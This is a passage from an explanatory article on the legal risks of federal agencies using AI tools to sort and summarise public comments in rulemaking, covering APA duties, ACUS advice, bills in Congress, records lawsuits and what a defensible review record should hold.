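These duties concern the points commenters raise and don't entitle anyone to a particular place in a ranking. If a tool puts polished letters first but staff still read and answer the others, the agency probably hasn't broken any rule. If the tool marks the small manufacturer's letter non-substantive and the final rule never mentions tank seals, the manufacturer can show a court a significant comment that went unanswered. The manufacturer doesn't have to prove whether the tool marked the letter down for its prose, misread it or failed to open the attachment, because the legal problem is the same in each case.

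The table applies the cases to the solvent rule. The last column is inference.

| What the tool did | What staff did | Likely legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked a polished letter above the manufacturer's | Read and answered both | None |
| Marked the manufacturer's letter non-substantive | Published the rule without mentioning tank seals | Strong ground for a challenge |
| Marked the manufacturer's letter non-substantive | Answered the same objection from a trade association | Probably little, because the agency addressed the point |
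| Summarized "cannot be done in 12 months" as "asked for more time" | Replied that 12 months was a fair compromise | Serious, because nobody answered the factual claim |
| Counted reworded chatbot letters as separate evidence of support | Cited the count as a reason for the rule | The agency would have to defend the count |

The third row reflects another part of the APA, which requires courts to consider whether an error was prejudicial. A challenger generally has to show that the error could have affected the outcome.

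Most of the effects that researchers have measured are too small to count as "severely skewed". A court would be unlikely to strike down a rule over the 1% average gap that Kim and colleagues found between street vendors and financial analysts. A challenger could make a much stronger case from the one summary in that experiment that left out a letter's whole argument. An agency could pass a paired test, showing no average preference, and still lose in court because a summary left out one letter's argument.

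Courts require agencies that rely on mathematical models to explain their assumptions and methods, defend any part that someone challenges, and be "conscious of the limits of the model". Ascher and Lewis argue that the same should hold for language models. If an agency's own test showed that its tool misses more points in human-written letters than in AI-written ones, and staff changed nothing, a challenger who obtained the results could argue that the agency knew of the limit and ignored it. But an agency that skipped the test would struggle to explain why it trusted the tool.

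### How much officials can delegate

The strongest legal objections concern agencies that hand nearly all the work to a model. Ascher and Lewis consider a case in which a model chooses the policy, justifies it and rebuts the comments, and a person quickly approves the result. DOGE's proposal came close to this, allowing 12 minutes for a person to review a deregulatory proposal and 0.01 seconds of human review per comment, or less than 17 minutes for 100,000 comments. They argue that an agency working this way would not have deliberated, and that a court might find its stated reasons "contrived".

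They also suggest that a model could breach the duty not to prejudge a rule, because its prompt may prevent it from conceding that a critic is right. This is their weakest argument, because the test is whether an official has an "unalterably closed mind", and an official who can overrule the model may have an open one. By their own account, nobody is known to have met that standard.

Skerry, writing for Public Citizen, opposes using AI at any stage of rulemaking. Skerry predicts that the Transportation Department's plan to draft rules with AI will probably fail in court, and argues that checking an AI-built record properly would take longer than having experts build it. That may be true of a rule's scientific evidence, where a checker must also look for missing studies, but the argument is less convincing for sorting 40,000 near-identical letters.

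Others see little legal difficulty as long as officials make the decisions. DOGE's former general counsel has written that agencies still need lawyers and policy experts to do "substantial work" after using every available AI tool, and EPA says people supervise its comment processing throughout. In *Agencies, Not Courts, Should Develop Administrative Common Law for AI*, Crews objects to judges taking the lead. Congress wrote the APA for the concerns of 1946, and judges later developed much of the doctrine on rulemaking. If courts accepted Crews's view, they would be slower to create special requirements for AI.

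The two sides are closer than they appear. Ascher and Lewis accept that real human involvement would change their analysis, and they defer the question of more modest uses of AI. The D.C. Circuit has allowed agencies to use sophisticated computer methods while insisting that responsibility for policy remain "with the agency rather than the computer". The two sides still disagree about how much a person has to do. An official who reads accurate summaries, and opens the letters when something looks odd, has a good claim to have considered the comments, much stronger than that of an official who approves a response after reading only the model's version of the objection.

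The practical obstacle to using a model for comment review is checking its work. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* advises agencies not to use a model where checking its work would take as much effort as doing the work. The essay leaves open whether this applies to large dockets. Reading a sample of the comments can't rule out that the model missed a point elsewhere, and one missed point may be all a challenger needs.

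### What the Administrative Conference recommends

ACUS addressed machine-written comments before ChatGPT existed. Its Recommendation 2021-1, adopted in June 2021, covers mass comments, falsely attributed comments and computer-generated comments, which it defines as comments whose substantive content came from software rather than people. The recommendation isn't binding. ACUS advises agencies to:

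- flag comments that they have identified as computer-generated, or store them separately, and note this in the docket
- disclose in the final rule any comments they relied on that they know are computer-generated
- publish their policies on posting and using such comments
- use software that can find the unique content in a large set of comments.

The definition depends on who supplied the substance of a comment, but detectors analyze its wording. If a plant owner gives a chatbot the facts about tank seals and asks it to write the letter, the owner has supplied the substance, so the letter probably isn't computer-generated under the definition. A detector might flag it anyway. An agency that followed the first recommendation by running a detector would mislabel such letters, and if its comment tool received the flags, they might also create a label effect.

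ACUS took no position on how much weight agencies should give to different kinds of comments, and two of its senior fellows disagreed about this in separate statements. Richard Pierce wrote that comments merely stating support or opposition have no value to an agency's decision, which implies that a tool could drop them without loss. Nina Mendelson replied that the APA invites "views" as well as data, and that many rules involve values, such as the dignity of wheelchair users. On her view, a tool that drops bare opinions discards something the statute protects, and the agency should at least briefly acknowledge those opinions.

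Mendelson also argued that a commenter's identity can be important context, since a comment on disability access means more when it comes from a wheelchair user. An agency that hides personal details from its model should therefore leave in descriptions of any experience that supports the commenter's argument.

ACUS may update this advice after its current study of comment processing. On October 26, 2026, it asked people who have commented on federal rules about their experience. Answers are due by 10:00 a.m. Eastern time on December 28. The study includes AI, how agencies buy their tools, and how they use contractors, according to ACUS's April description on Notice & Comment. Agencies are likely to adopt any resulting recommendations promptly, according to National Law Review, even though they won't be binding. Anyone with evidence about model preferences could ask ACUS to recommend paired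 tests, which the 2021 recommendation doesn't mention.

### Bills in Congress

The main bill on machine-written comments is H.R. 9643, the Comment Integrity and Management Act. The House passed an earlier version in May 2024, according to the Office of Rep. Clay Higgins, who sponsors the current one. In the latest action listed in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026), a committee voted 24 to 19 on July 22, 2026 to send an amended version to the full House. Legis1 reports that Republicans cast every vote in favor and Democrats cast every vote against.

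The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026) would require agencies to verify, as far as possible, that a human submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments and adopt a policy on posting and considering computer-generated ones. The Government Accountability Office would report within two years on how common computer-generated comments are and how they affect rulemaking.

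Verifying the sender wouldn't reveal who wrote the text. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's letter would pass the check, and an advocacy group's software might fail it even when submitting letters that people wrote themselves. The bill, much like ACUS, defines computer-generated comments as those whose substance software "primarily" produced, so agencies would have the same trouble identifying them.

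Two details of the bill could affect model review. Labels on mass comments would have to be machine-readable, so an agency's comment tool might read them. Researchers have tested labels that name a text's author but apparently not labels that mark it as part of a campaign, so nobody knows whether campaign labels would lower a tool's ratings. The bill states that it doesn't affect how agencies consider mass comments, but it has no such provision for computer-generated ones, so an agency might adopt a policy of giving those less weight. The bill wouldn't repeal the duty to respond to significant points, so the agency would still risk overlooking one.

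Congress Docket's *American Voices in Federal Lands Act* (2025) describes another bill, in the Senate, that would have the Bureau of Land Management consider comments only from US citizens and deter participation through AI. A committee reported it in December 2025. H.R. 67, which Skerry opposes, would add AI to the tools agencies can use to assess mass comments. None of the three bills, as described in these sources, would require an agency to test its tool for a preference between human and machine prose.

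### Suits over records

The known lawsuits seek information about AI in rulemaking rather than the reversal of a rule, partly because challengers have limited access to evidence. A manufacturer can read the final rule and notice that it never mentions tank seals. But to prove that officials relied on a skewed summary, the manufacturer needs the summary, and agencies usually leave internal deliberations out of the record they give a court. It can request such documents under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), although agencies can withhold some of them.

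Student Defense's *Complaint* (2025), which began the October suit against the Education Department, also asks who supplies any AI systems that analyze comments. On June 4, 2026, the group sued the department again. Student Defense (2026) reports that the department had not answered two February requests about AI in rulemaking or three March requests about AI in the office that handles student-loan complaints. The law normally gives agencies 20 business days to respond.

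Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, sued four agencies in October 2025 for records about SweetREX and other uses of AI in deregulation. The case was still unresolved in May 2026, according to Skerry. If the litigation produces prompts or summaries, lawyers could compare them with the comments in the docket. That comparison would be the first public evidence of how such a tool treated real commenters.

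### What a defensible record holds

An agency should assume that a judge may one day read its account of the review. Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, describe the duty to give reasons as a duty to show one's work. Skerry quotes a list by Governing for Impact, the group where Ascher and Lewis work, of what an agency may have to explain in court. It covers how the product was designed and tuned, how staff prompted it, and how they checked its answers. For a comment review, a useful record would include:

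- the model's name and exact version, its settings, the dates of use and any update during the review
- every prompt, including standing instructions that staff don't normally see
- the results of paired tests and accuracy checks, including bad ones, and what staff changed in response
- the tool's label for each comment, the passage it relied on, and any correction by staff
- which comments people read in full, which they saw only in summary, and which nobody opened.

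*Some First Principles* recommends that officials see the prompts when they review a model's work, so they can spot leading questions. To record which version of a model it used, an agency may need a contract term, because if the vendor updates the model without notice, the agency may be unable to tell a court which version processed the comments.

Specific numbers about human reading are more useful to a judge than a general promise of oversight such as "Humans remained involved throughout." A judge can assess a statement like "Staff read all 2,000 comments that the tool marked substantive and a random 300 of the 8,000 it set aside."

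An agency can check a model's accuracy on old dockets as well as the current one. *Some First Principles* suggests having a model summarize comments from a past rulemaking and comparing the result with the agency's own analysis. For a new proposal, staff could pick out the comments they consider significant before consulting the model, then see whether its summaries include them. These checks measure how often the model misses a point. The agency still needs a paired test to find out whether the model misses more points in human-written letters than in AI-written ones.

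A FedRAMP certificate can't replace either test, because it doesn't cover fairness or accuracy. A certified service could keep a manufacturer's trade secrets safe and still leave the manufacturer's objection out of the summary. The certificate also doesn't cover the agency's own prompts or the comments, which both affect the result.

The record should make omissions easy to find. Before the agency finishes the rule, staff can list every claim extracted from the docket, with its comment numbers, next to the agency's response. If a claim has no response, a person must decide whether it is significant and, if it isn't, write down why. The comments the tool set aside should stay searchable too, since a search for "seal" would take a few seconds and might turn up the manufacturer's letter.

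Courts judge a rule on the reasons the agency gave when it acted. Staff who find the letter a week before publication can still correct the cost estimate or explain why the omission doesn't change the result. If the agency's lawyers find it only after the manufacturer sues, they generally can't supply the missing answer in a brief.
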